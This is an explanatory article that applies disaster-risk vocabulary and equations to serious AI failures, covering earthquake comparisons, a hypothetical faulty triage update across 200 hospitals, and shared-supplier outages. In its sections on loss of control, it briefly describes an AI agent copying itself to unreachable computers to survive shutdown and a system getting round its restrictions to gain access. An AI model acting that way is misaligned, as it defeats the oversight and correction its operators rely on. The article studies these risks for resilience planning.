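# Societal vulnerability to serious AI failures: what makes the damage worse, and what resilience can do

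## Why does the same shock do more damage in one society than in another?

Societal vulnerability to AI failure is the set of conditions in a society that make the harm worse when an artificial intelligence (AI) system breaks down, makes mistakes, is used by a criminal or gets out of control. The idea of vulnerability comes from research on earthquakes, floods, storms and famines. Disaster researchers noticed long ago that the size of the physical event explains only part of the loss. Similar shaking can kill far more people in one city than in another because the cities differ in how they build, what they can afford, how well their officials work and whether anyone remembers the last earthquake.

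No AI failure has yet done damage on the scale of a great earthquake. Lessons about what would make an AI failure worse therefore have to come from other disasters, and they apply to AI only by analogy.

### The vocabulary

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) maintains the standard terms for disaster risk, which the UN General Assembly adopted in February 2017. *Understanding disaster risk*, on UNDRR's PreventionWeb site, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption, so a chemical leak counts as well as a cyclone. Exposure is the presence of people, housing, infrastructure and other assets in places the hazard can reach. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make those people and assets more susceptible to the hazard's impact.

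Exposure and vulnerability are easily confused. The UN office UNISDR (2015) used "exposure" for location and "vulnerability" for susceptibility to harm. A family living above an active fault is exposed to earthquakes, and is also vulnerable if their roof is likely to collapse in one.

Three further terms describe what a society can do about a shock. UNDRR's *Capacity* (2017) defines coping capacity as the ability of people, organisations and systems to manage adverse conditions with the skills and resources they have. The UN climate panel's definition, reproduced in Fraunhofer's *Coping Capacity*, limits this to the short and medium term. Adaptive capacity is the longer-run counterpart. UNDRR's entry on capacity does not define it, but Evidence on Demand's *Glossary* (2016), written for British aid officials, describes it as the ability to adjust to a disturbance, moderate the damage and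 cope with the consequences. Because that description overlaps heavily with coping capacity, it is more useful to distinguish the two by time. Rescue crews and spare generators are part of coping capacity, while a building code that engineers rewrite after an earthquake is part of adaptive capacity.

Resilience is the broadest of the terms. It means the ability to resist, absorb, adapt to and recover from a hazard in good time while keeping essential functions going. A society can be resilient because it suffers little damage or because it recovers quickly.

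### Risk as a product

Disaster researchers often compress all this into one line:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Suppose a valley has a 1 in 100 chance of a severe flood each year, 10,000 people live on the valley floor, and such a flood would kill 1 in 200 of them. The expected loss is 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.005, or half a death a year. Better warnings that halved the death rate would prevent a quarter of a death a year. If only 1,000 people lived there, the same improvement would prevent only a tenth as many deaths. So the value of reducing one factor depends on the size of the others, and if any factor is zero, the risk is zero.

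Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, in *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, use a shorter form, R = H × V, with exposure folded into the count of vulnerable people who are in the wrong place at the wrong time. They call it a "pseudo-equation", and the name is fair. Nobody has a unit for the enforcement of building codes or for trust in officials, so in most real cases there is nothing to multiply. The factors also refuse to stay put. A brick house that loses a few tiles in moderate shaking may collapse in violent shaking, which means its vulnerability is a different number at each strength of the hazard. People who model losses for a living need something longer:

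Expected loss = Σ (probability of each event) × Σ (value of each asset × fraction of it lost at the intensity it would meet in that event)

Here vulnerability is a curve showing how much damage a hazard does at each level of severity, and exposure is a map of the people and things it could reach. The multiplication signs in the short version mean that the three factors interact. A disaster needs a hazard, something in its path, and a weakness in what is there.

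A second version, common in training manuals, divides by the ability to cope:

Risk = (Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability) ÷ Coping capacity

Dividing by coping capacity is a useful reminder that rescue and repair matter, but the second formula is mathematically worse than the first. As capacity approaches zero, the calculated risk approaches infinity, though a flood cannot kill more people than live in the valley. The formula also makes it easy to count coping twice. Wisner and colleagues define vulnerability as whatever influences a person's capacity to anticipate, cope with, resist and recover from a hazard, so their V already includes coping. UNDRR lists the helpful factors separately, under capacity. Either approach works if an analyst uses it consistently. Even so, PreventionWeb cautions against treating capacity as simply the opposite of vulnerability, because poor and vulnerable people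 have capacities too, as the rescue work in Haiti showed.

### Where vulnerability comes from

The equation includes vulnerability but doesn't explain where it comes from. The best-known explanation is the pressure-and-release model, which Piers Blaikie, Terry Cannon, Ian Davis and Ben Wisner set out in the 1990s and restated in the second edition of their textbook, *At Risk* (Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, 2003). In this model, people are caught between two pressures, with the hazard on one side and a three-step chain of social causes on the other.

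Vulnerability starts with root causes, which may be remote in time or place: who holds power, who owns land, and how a society distributes income and knowledge. Dynamic pressures, among which the book lists rapid urban growth, war, foreign debt, and the degradation of soil and forest, then turn these causes into unsafe conditions. These are the specific forms that vulnerability takes in a particular place, such as a shack on a ravine slope, a wall without steel in it, or a craftsman whose home, tools and savings are all under one roof.

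Hillside slums show how poverty can expose people to disasters. Newcomers to a city cannot afford land near the jobs, and commuting from the edge would take a large share of their wages, so they build on the only available land within reach, a slope where heavy rain can cause landslides. Moving people away does not solve the problem if their reason for living there remains. After the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City, many working-class residents refused to relocate to the outskirts.

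"Release" means reducing the pressure along the same chain. A city can strengthen the house, which deals with the unsafe condition. It can also go one step further back and enforce a building code or provide cheap transport, or go further still and change who owns the land. Wisner and colleagues acknowledge that officials prefer technical measures such as strengthening houses, because changes such as land ownership mean altering how power operates.

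The model sorts causes but does not measure them. Even one historical process can fall at two levels. Wisner and colleagues class the Spanish decision of 1521 to put Mexico City on a drained lake bed as a root cause, and the city's present growth as a dynamic pressure. A bigger worry is that, in hindsight, a researcher can trace some path from any disaster back to colonial rule or land tenure. That path is only a plausible story unless somebody also looks at places with the same history and no disaster. Wisner and colleagues concede that the chain of causes explains little in some cases, such as the 1986 disaster at Lake Nyos in Cameroon, where a cloud of carbon dioxide from the lake killed 1,700 people in their sleep, rich and poor alike.

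### Haiti and Chile, 2010

Two earthquakes six weeks apart have become the standard illustration. On 12 January 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti, and on 27 February one of magnitude 8.8 struck Chile. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale. By the formula in USGS's *"Try It Yourself" Calculator*, from the US Geological Survey, energy grows by a factor of 10^1.5, about 32, with each whole unit. The ratio between the two is therefore

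10^(1.5 × (8.8 − 7.0)) = 10^2.7 ≈ 501

Chile's earthquake released some 500 times the energy, and Haiti's killed far more people. How many more is surprisingly hard to say.

Chile's death toll is fairly certain. Early counts were slightly above 700, and USGS's *Earthquake Summary Map* (2010) later gave at least 523 dead, about 12,000 injured and 370,000 damaged houses. Estimates of Haiti's death toll differ by a factor of about seven. The government's figure was 222,570 until early 2011, when it rose to 316,000; the main international disaster database kept the lower number, as *Timing and type of disaster severity data available on Internet* records. Independent estimates are far smaller. Doocy, Cherewick and Kirsch (2013), in *Mortality following the Haitian earthquake of 2010*, surveyed 1,197 affected households a year afterwards and found 24 deaths per 1,000 people, from which they estimated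 between 49,033 and 86,555 deaths in total. They also report two other studies, one with a central estimate of 111,794 and the other with a range of 46,190 to 84,961.

Daniell, Khazai and Wenzel (2013), in *Uncovering the 2010 Haiti earthquake death toll*, used building damage and burial records to estimate that about 137,000 people died. They noticed that the official figures for dead and injured had both jumped by about 100,000 on 6 February 2010, which suggests that the figures did not come from actual counts. Their own estimate is also uncertain. Wald (2013), in *Review of "Uncovering the 2010 Haiti earthquake death toll"*, asked for major revisions and suggested that the true toll may be unknowable. The household survey probably undercounts deaths, since interviewers could not find families in which everyone had died. Across the full range of estimates, Haiti lost between 90 and 600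 times as many people as Chile, so the contrast holds whichever estimate is used, though quoting 316,000 as a fact overstates it.

The contrast between the Haiti and Chile earthquakes can be split into exposure and vulnerability. USGS's *M 7.0* and *M 8.8* provide the physical facts in the table, and Wayman's (2012) *Chile's quake larger but less destructive than Haiti's* provides the distances.

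| | Haiti | Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Depth | 13 km | 22.9 km |
| Distance from the capital | about 25 km | about 325 km |
| Local time | 4:53 p.m. | 3:34 a.m. |
| Strongest shaking (Mercalli scale) | IX, "violent" | VIII, "severe" |
| Deaths | about 46,000 to 316,000 | at least 523 |

The difference in the row on shaking explains much of the paradox. Buildings are damaged by the shaking of the ground beneath them, not by the earthquake's total energy, and the ground shook harder under Haiti's towns. Chile's rupture ran nearly 500 km along the coast, largely offshore, and shaking weakens with distance and depth. Emile Okal, a geophysicist interviewed in Lovett's *Why Chile fared better than Haiti*, adds that giant earthquakes put much of their extra energy into slow vibrations, which do little to knock down walls. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Tale of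 2 quakes*, eight Haitian cities and towns, including the capital, had "violent" shaking or worse, while no Chilean urban area had more than "severe" shaking. An engineer might classify the strength of shaking at a given spot as hazard, but distance and depth also determine how many people experience strong shaking, which is a matter of exposure.

Haiti's 2021 earthquake offers a rough check, because the location was different but the country was much the same. The earthquake had a magnitude of 7.2, stronger than the one in 2010, and a depth of only 10 km, but it struck the less crowded southwest. It killed about 2,200 people, according to Interconnected Disaster Risks' *Haiti earthquake*. That is at most a twentieth of the 2010 toll. Haiti was still poorly built in 2021, so the location must account for much of the difference.

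Vulnerability still explains much of the difference in deaths. Haiti's earthquake struck in late afternoon, when many people were outdoors, whereas Chile's struck when most people were in bed, so the timing favoured Haiti. Chile had 523 deaths, including tsunami victims, or about 1.4 for every 1,000 damaged houses. In Haiti, engineers judged that around 200,000 buildings needed repair or reconstruction, and even 49,000 deaths would be about 245 for every 1,000 of those. The comparison is crude, because harder shaking does worse damage and the two countries counted damage differently, but the gap is more than a hundredfold, which allows for a lot of error.

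Comparisons within Port-au-Prince are better evidence, because everyone there experienced the same earthquake. Doocy and colleagues found 33 deaths per 1,000 among people who lived in multistorey buildings and 19 per 1,000 among those in single-storey ones. After they adjusted for age and crowding, the odds of death were about twice as high in the taller buildings. People under metal roofs had odds of death about a third lower than people under concrete or brick, though this figure is unadjusted.

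Stark (2010), in *Why Haiti Suffered More Than Chile*, writes that poverty ultimately kills most people in an earthquake, though later in the article he ranks population density, distance and depth as the most important factors. Poverty does matter, because it limits what a country can spend on inspectors and steel. Within Haiti, though, the deaths did not depend only on income. Daniell and colleagues report that luxury hotels and the UN mission's headquarters collapsed, while the capital's largest slum had fewer casualties than its damage would suggest, because its houses were low and had sheet-metal roofs. The danger came from heavy buildings that nobody had designed for an earthquake or checked.

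Chile had been through 13 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more since 1973, and Scott Ashford, an engineer whom Lovett also interviewed, rates its building codes as comparable to California's and says they are backed by inspections. In Haiti, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Haiti 2010 Earthquake*, builders, planners and emergency services took no account of earthquakes at all. Haiti's history shows that adaptive capacity can lapse when a hazard does not recur for long enough. After earthquakes destroyed Port-au-Prince in 1751 and 1770, the authorities required people to build in wood and banned masonry. The last major earthquake on the fault system came in 1860. By 2010, 95 percent of the people in the survey by Doocy and colleagues had been living in homes with concrete or brick walls.

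Coping capacity failed as well. Daniell and colleagues note that fewer than half of those trapped under a collapsed building are still alive two to six hours later. Haiti had no coordinated response in those hours, with roads, telephones and hospitals out of action and foreign teams still on their way. Trapped people had to rely on neighbours. Studies of other earthquakes suggest that people already at the scene rescue over 90 percent of the lightly trapped.

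In the pressure-and-release model, the unsafe condition was heavy, unchecked masonry, and the dynamic pressure behind it was a capital that grew faster than anyone could plan or inspect. *Interconnected Disaster Risks* traces the root causes to slavery and to Haiti's diplomatic isolation and reparations debt after independence, while *The Cost of Regime Survival* (Charles, 2021) traces them to how Haiti's rulers governed after the revolution. These are reasonable explanations for the state's weakness, but they are much harder to test than the claim about roofs, and any estimate of the share of deaths due to colonial debt would probably be meaningless.

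### What a serious AI failure is

A serious AI failure is an outage, error, misuse or loss of control of an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. In the equation, it is the hazard. The closest thing to an agreed list of such hazards is the *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped to produce, with nominees from more than 30 countries. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable behaviour and loss of control. The systemic risks are slower changes, in jobs and in human autonomy, and resemble a change in the society's own condition more than a shock to it.

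In an outage, the simplest kind of failure, the system stops working. Suppose an ambulance service uses AI to rank emergency calls, and the supplier's data centre loses power. The dispatchers must then rank the calls themselves, which they can do only if they still know how. The report's chapter list has no heading for outages, which fit most naturally under reliability.

In a shared error, the system keeps running but makes the same mistake everywhere it is used. For example, several hundred clinics might check prescriptions with one model that fails to flag a dangerous combination of two drugs. A clinic that asks a neighbouring clinic for a second opinion gets the same wrong answer, so the mistake can continue for months.

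Misuse can cause harm even when the AI system works as its user wants. A criminal group could use AI to break into a water company's computers and shut down the pumps. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. They also consider AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail well documented, but say there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

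Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) might copy itself onto computers its developer cannot reach and keep running after the developer tries to shut it down.

How serious an AI failure is depends partly on what people use the system for. If a model goes down for a day, students who use it for homework lose an evening, but people may die if ambulance dispatchers use it too.

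## How well does the disaster framework fit failures of AI?

Researchers began to apply the concepts of hazard, exposure and vulnerability to AI in the late 2010s. The concepts reached AI through the study of existential risks, which are events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Early researchers in that field focused almost entirely on hazards. They mostly listed things that could kill everyone, such as an asteroid, a nuclear war or an AI far more capable than people, and asked how to stop each one.

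### The case against studying hazards alone

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) argued in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* that focusing on huge hazards is too narrow. They described existential risk as the familiar product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. A huge hazard is enough to end civilisation, they argued, but a fairly ordinary shock could also do so if society has become fragile enough. Such a collapse might be slow and dull to watch, hence the title.

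Liu and colleagues had two practical complaints. The first was that removing one hazard leaves other routes to collapse open. Better control of AI systems, for example, does not protect an electricity grid from a solar flare. The second was that a neat technical fix may give governments an excuse to stop there. They say politicians could seize on subsidies for technical AI safety research in place of harder reforms. They offer this as a possibility, not as something they observed, and it is just as easy to imagine that a government that has paid for safety research might take the subject more seriously afterwards.

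Several of their AI examples involve systems far short of superintelligence. Surveillance software that helps catch someone engineering a virus could also help a dictator find dissidents. It might also reveal where a rival country hides its nuclear weapons, and a government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them first.

They cite historians of collapsed civilisations, some of whom describe small shocks causing the collapse of societies that had grown fragile. This evidence has the same hindsight problem as the pressure-and-release model, since nobody has counted the fragile societies that survived similar shocks.

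Liu and colleagues also make an exception for hazards so large that vulnerability and exposure would hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable. Probably the most important question about where the framework applies is whether a hostile superintelligence belongs in that group. If it does, every society is about equally helpless against it, and the risk can be lowered only by reducing the hazard itself.

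Their main contribution is to sort vulnerabilities and exposures by how people come to have them. The secret software flaw and the chip flaws in this table come from their lists, and the other examples apply their definitions to AI.

| Class | Origin | Vulnerability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | It comes with being human | People die within days without water, so a failure of AI-run pumps is dangerous anywhere | Nobody lives beyond the reach of a virus that someone designs with AI |
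| Passive | Nobody acted (omission) | A country has no plan for losing a major AI service | A clinic relies on a model it has never heard of, because its software supplier uses one |
| Active | People acted carelessly (negligence) | Security flaws remain in chips that computers everywhere use, and an AI system could exploit them | A power company connects an AI agent directly to its controls |
| Intentional | Someone wants it that way | An intelligence service keeps a software flaw secret for its own attacks, and an AI system finds the same flaw | An army puts AI in charge of weapons so that its rivals will fear it |

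The classes are most useful for working out who could reduce a vulnerability. No law can change the human need for water. Fixing an omission requires someone to spend money, while courts and inspectors already deal with negligence. An intended weakness will remain until the people who benefit from it change their minds.

Liu and colleagues' categories of vulnerability are loose. They admit that the difference between passive and active vulnerabilities can be small, and they list misaligned AI, which most people would call a hazard, as an intended vulnerability. They also define exposure as the interface between hazard and vulnerability. The UN defines it less vaguely, as the people and assets in harm's way. Liu and colleagues also warn that a remedy can cause new harm. For example, a hospital that buys a second AI model to check the first now has two suppliers that can fail.

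### Spread, and the question of what is vulnerable

The risk equation has no term for how harm spreads. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024; first appeared in 2018) adds one by splitting each scenario into a critical system that breaks down, a mechanism that spreads the breakdown around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit it. In the paper's example, an asteroid strikes because nobody can deflect it, dust spreads through the atmosphere, and the food system fails for lack of sunlight.

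Avin and colleagues include weaponised AI among the eight scenarios they classify this way. The classification is useful because it shows where scenarios overlap. Asteroids, super-eruptions and nuclear war could all block the sun, so a way of producing food without sunlight would help with all three. The nearest equivalent for AI is a digital system that keeps working through both accidents and attacks. Avin and colleagues add that a measure does not deserve priority just because it covers several risks, since cost and effectiveness matter too.

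*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) brought the equation to machine-learning researchers and assigned a branch of safety research to each factor. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, reduces the hazard. Monitoring reduces exposure. Robustness, meaning a model's ability to withstand attacks and unusual situations, reduces vulnerability. A fourth branch, systemic safety, addresses all three factors.

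The meaning of "vulnerability" changed, however, when the disaster framework was applied to AI. When a developer makes a model harder to fool, the model becomes less vulnerable, but a hospital that relies on it is no better prepared for the failures that remain. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) has the same ambiguity. It counts poverty and lack of education as vulnerabilities, as a disaster researcher would, but treats the AI system as the exposed asset. In a study of societal vulnerability, people and services are exposed, and the AI system is the source of the hazard.

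Engineers often define risk without the disaster framework's terms. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) follows the international standards for product safety and defines AI risk by the likelihood of an event and the severity of its outcome. This definition is valid, but "severity" includes factors as different as the strength of a cyber attack and the number of nurses on duty. The disaster framework divides severity into parts that different people can change.

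In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a report for the UN's disaster office, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked experts which of the 302 hazards on the UN's standard list could grow into a global catastrophe. Respondents pointed out that AI was missing from the list.

### Sudden collapse, slow collapse and failure to recover

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to an AI catastrophe. In the decisive route, one superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster that ends humanity or its prospects. In the accumulative route, many smaller AI harms wear down institutions, markets and trust for years, until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

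Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos have ruined public debate, automation has removed nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people trust neither their governments nor their devices. Then an AI-driven cyber attack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars. In the disaster framework, the risk on the decisive route comes almost entirely from the hazard, while on the accumulative route earlier AI failures create the vulnerability that makes a later one fatal.

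Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, pointing to Covid-19. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble in one region can quickly reach all the others, but most institutions came through it, so it is weak evidence for collapse beyond recovery. Stauffer and colleagues put the deaths at 6 to 20 million, roughly 0.1 percent of the world's population. Researchers in the field usually call something a global catastrophe only if the loss is at least about a hundred times greater.

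A second objection is that nobody could track how so many small harms add up. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real and that a simpler model would miss it. That is true, but she does not say where the critical thresholds lie, and without them almost any decade with serious problems would fit the hypothesis.

The UN's criteria for hazards show the same difficulty. According to UNDRR and ISC's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), the original list included a hazard only if it could affect a community, had a measurable place and time, and left people able to act both before and after it. An outage meets all three criteria, but a slow loss of trust has no clear start or boundary. The list also left out underlying drivers of risk, such as climate change. The disaster framework therefore fits the blackout in Kasirzadeh's story much better than it fits the years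 leading up to it.

The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, describes a stage between the slow build-up and the disaster. Society enters a "state of vulnerability" once an advanced AI system has, or could get, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control if something sets it off. People can create this state by giving the system access to critical services because it is useful or because competitors have done so. The system can also create it by getting round its restrictions.

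In the UN's terms, most of this is hazard and exposure, because it concerns what the system can do and what it can reach rather than how well people would cope.

The trigger is either misalignment or what Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction. Their example of a malfunction is a rare string of letters that led older GPT models to explain the word "distribute" when a user asked about something else. They rightly conclude that even perfect alignment would leave some risk. But such a glitch normally makes a system less competent, so it is harder to see how it would stop people from regaining control.

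They also argue that most paths out of this state lead to loss of control eventually. "Eventually" covers a great range. If the chance in any year is p, the chance of at least one loss of control in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the annual probability p is 1 percent, the chance of at least one occurrence over a century is 63 percent, compared with 1 percent if p is 0.01 percent. Stix and colleagues do not estimate p, so they show that the risk builds up over time but not how fast.

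How bad a loss of control would be depends on whether people could recover from it. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the version of the equation that divides by the ability to cope, and they accept that the result is infinite for a powerful AI that nobody can bring back under control. With an infinite result, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would be exactly as bad as a one-in-ten chance.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, avoid the problem by treating catastrophe and failed recovery as separate events:

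P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance that humanity avoids permanent loss, given that a catastrophe has happened. Permanent loss means extinction, an irreversible collapse, or people permanently losing any real say over their future. The last term is included because people could give up that say gradually, without any disaster. Nothing in the formula can exceed 1, so it gives sensible answers even when recovery is impossible.

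Q can fall even when a policy makes permanent loss less likely. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10 percent, with 9 percentage points for disasters that humanity would recover from and 1 for disasters it would not. Q is then 0.9. Now suppose a new safety rule cuts the recoverable part to 1 point and the unrecoverable part to 0.5. The chance of permanent loss has halved, yet Q has fallen to 0.67. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point in general terms, which means nobody should judge a policy by the odds of recovery alone.

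### A faulty update in 200 hospitals

A smaller case, with hypothetical numbers, shows how the factors work together. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same AI model to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, a process called triage. One night the supplier sends out an update, and the model starts ranking some older patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as able to wait.

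The hazard is the faulty update. Say there is a 1 in 20 chance of one each year.

Exposure is the number of patients the model reaches. If 200 hospitals use it and each sees 150 emergency patients a day, the model ranks 30,000 people daily. If it gets 1 in 500 of them dangerously wrong, that is 60 patients a day.

What happens to those 60 patients depends on vulnerability. Suppose the nurses are used to accepting the model's ranking and correct only one mistake in five. Then 48 patients a day wait too long. If the delay kills one in ten of them, an average of 4.8 people die each day.

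Coping capacity is how quickly the hospitals notice the failure and switch to a fallback, such as the previous version of the model or a paper checklist. If that takes ten days, 48 people die. If the failure has a 1 in 20 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is 2.4 deaths a year.

| Change | Factor it reduces or improves | Deaths per faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 48 |
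| The supplier tests updates on old cases and catches half of the faulty ones | Hazard | 48, but half as often |
| The supplier sends each update to 20 hospitals first | Exposure | 4.8 |
| Nurses judge for themselves first and catch nine mistakes in ten | Vulnerability | 6 |
| Hospitals go back to the old version after two days | Coping capacity | 9.6 |

The last three changes together would bring the toll down to about 0.1. Adaptive capacity is whether anyone makes them after the first disaster.

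The table's figures depend on somebody noticing the problem, which is less likely than it seems. Spread over 200 hospitals, 4.8 deaths a day is one extra death per hospital every six weeks, among elderly people who were already very ill. No single hospital would see a pattern in ten days, so somebody would have to compare records across all of them.

Sending the update to 20 hospitals first makes the total even smaller and harder to spot. If this delayed detection from ten days to forty, the toll would be about 19 instead of 4.8. But the supplier could also compare those hospitals with the 180 still on the old version, which is its best possible test. The staggered release may not work as well as the table suggests unless someone makes that comparison.

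The other frameworks highlight different features of the same event. In Avin and colleagues' framework, emergency care is the critical system and the supplier's update channel is the means of spread. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the lack of shared records is passive, because nobody set them up, while a decision to stop training nurses in triage would be active. Kasirzadeh's accumulative route would be several such updates over the years, with nurses a little less able to catch each one. Sienicki and Sienicki's distinction also applies on a small scale. The 48 deaths are one loss, and it would be another if a hospital could never again sort patients without the model.

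### An earthquake does not look for weak points

Earthquakes strike the strong house and the weak one alike, but a hacker tries the doors until one opens. A capable AI system might do the same. This matters for the arithmetic. Take ten water companies, each of which would lose $100 million in a successful attack, and suppose nine of them make themselves completely secure. If the attack falls on a company at random, the expected loss drops from $100 million to $10 million. If the attacker chooses the target, the loss is still $100 million:

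Random hazard: expected loss = Σ (chance that company i is hit × loss at company i)

Attacker with a choice: loss = the largest loss at any company

Real attackers fall somewhere in between, since they have limited time and don't know where every weakness is. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the word "threat" for a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability. Intent makes vulnerability matter more, but it also means that nobody can estimate the hazard before the vulnerability, because each weak point changes where the attack will fall. A minimum standard for every company protects better against an attacker than a high average across companies.

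Outages and shared errors don't raise this problem, because a bad update isn't aimed at the worst-run hospital. The problem is hardest with loss of control. In the second route that Stix and colleagues describe, the AI system creates new weak points by gaining access that nobody meant to give it, so a list of weaknesses that officials drew up beforehand would be out of date when they needed it.

### The factors rise together

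Multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability to estimate risk is simplest when each can change independently. Stauffer and colleagues warn that AI could increase all three at once. If a hospital gives its triage model more tasks, for example, the model can fail in more ways, more patients depend on it, and nurses get less practice. If each factor doubles, the risk is eight times as high.

Multiplying averages understates the harm when the hospitals that rely on the model most are also the worst at catching its mistakes. Imagine that half of the hospitals use the model for every patient and miss 80 percent of its mistakes, while the other half use it for a fifth of patients and miss 10 percent. Multiplying average use (0.6) by the average miss rate (0.45) gives 0.27. Calculating each group separately and then averaging gives (1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) ÷ 2, or 0.41, so the first method leaves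 out about a third of the harm.

Disaster researchers have always had this problem, since the poorest people in a city often live both on the steepest slopes and in the weakest houses. The remedy is to calculate risk separately for each place, as people who model earthquake losses already do. Sienicki and Sienicki go further and reject any single formula that multiplies all the factors of AI risk, because a zero for one factor would make the total zero. A model with no access to equipment would score zero for access, but it could still do harm if people acted on its advice.

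The disaster framework's assumption that halving one factor halves the risk does not hold for AI, because changing one factor can change another. In the earlier hospital example, the model makes 60 mistakes a day and nurses catch nine in ten, so 6 patients a day wait too long. If a better model made only 30 mistakes a day, but the nurses came to trust it and caught only one in five, 24 patients a day would wait too long, four times as many. Nobody knows how often people relax their checking this much, but a forecast that leaves it out could predict that risk will fall when it will actually rise.

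### There are few failures to learn from

Of the objections to the disaster framework, the one with the weakest answer is that there is no damage curve for societies that lose an AI service they depend on. Engineers can draw such a curve for brick houses because many brick houses have been through earthquakes of known strength.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) suggests one substitute: using lists of attack methods from cybersecurity and collections of past AI incidents to work out what could go wrong. This is a good way to avoid overlooking hazards, but it is little help in estimating how often they will occur, because the collections contain only incidents that someone noticed and reported.

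Another approach is to ask experts. Stauffer and colleagues used 254 survey responses to rank hazards by how much respondents agreed that each could escalate. All 26 people who answered on international armed conflict said that it could, while those who answered on flash floods split 38 to 39. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable 14 sectors and 7 kinds of actor are to 24 AI risks. It counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90 percent of answers were within one point of the median. This rule is generous because, when the median is 3, any answer from 2 to 4 counts, and people who picked numbers at random would fall in that range 60 percent of the time. Experts can also agree about something that none of them has seen, so consensus alone doesn't show that their ratings are accurate.

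Smaller disasters of other kinds may be a better guide, at least to human behaviour. Avin and colleagues give the example of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, where the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. A ministry that both promotes and inspects AI in hospitals would have the same conflict of interest, which people can recognise without estimating the probability of a failure.

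Some of the factors can also be measured before a disaster happens. A health ministry can count how many hospitals use the same triage model. It can run an exercise in which one of them works without the model for a morning, and measure how long patients wait. The chance of a faulty update, and the share of patients who would die from one, will remain guesswork until there are more failures to study. For now, the framework is much more useful for comparing how prepared two hospitals are than for predicting how many people would die in either.

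## What happens when many services rely on the same few AI and cloud suppliers?

The 200 hospitals in the triage example went wrong on the same night because they used the same model. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which several services fail at once because they share a component or weakness. A country can have thousands of separately managed hospitals, banks and water companies and still lose many of them together if they all depend on one data centre. In a cascade, by contrast, one service fails and takes down others that need it. Big outages usually involve both.

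### Ten services, one supplier

Suppose ten services are each down on 1 percent of days, or three to four days a year. If each has its own supplier, and the suppliers fail independently, the expected number down on any given day is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The chance that all ten are down together is 0.01¹⁰, which is effectively zero.

If all ten instead rely on one supplier that is also down on 1 percent of days, the expected number down on any given day is still 0.1, and no single customer notices a change in reliability. But all ten are down together on three or four days a year.

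How much this matters depends on how harm grows. When one hospital closes its emergency department, ambulances drive to the next one, but when ten close there may be no next one. A simple way to represent this is to let harm grow with the square of the number down, so that ten failures on one day do 100 times the harm of one:

Ten suppliers: expected harm = (10 × 0.01 × 0.99) + 0.1² = 0.109

One supplier: expected harm = 0.01 × 10² = 1

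The shared supplier does about nine times as much harm as separate suppliers. To do the same harm as they do, it would have to be down on only 0.109 percent of days, or about one day in two and a half years. For n services that are each down a fraction p of the time, the shared supplier's downtime must be lower by a factor of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)p). When outages are rare, that factor is roughly the number of services that share the supplier.

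The answer depends heavily on the assumption that harm grows with the square of the number of services down. If harm grows with the power 1.5 instead, the shared supplier does only about three times the harm, and if harm grows in proportion, sharing makes no difference. Sharing is better when people need every service at once. For example, a clinic might be able to open only if all ten of its services work, including its phones, patient records and pharmacy link. With ten suppliers, at least one service is down on 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent, of days. With one supplier, the clinic closes on only 1 percent of days. Sharing is worse when the services are substitutes for one another.

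Real cases usually fall between full sharing and full independence. Suppose the ten suppliers are separate companies that rent space in the same building, and a tenth of each service's downtime comes from trouble with the building. Expected harm is then 0.197, 80 percent more than with full independence. Half of the expected harm comes from the one day in a thousand when trouble with the building stops every service.

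### What the services share

Chips are the bottom layer, and their supply is extremely concentrated. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors in AI data centres outside China, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, along with many chips for Nvidia's rivals. If TSMC's factories halted, chips already in use would keep running, but repairs and growth would slow over months. A flaw in the chips themselves, however, could cause sudden failures across many data centres at once, for example if thousands of operators learned of the same security hole on the same day.

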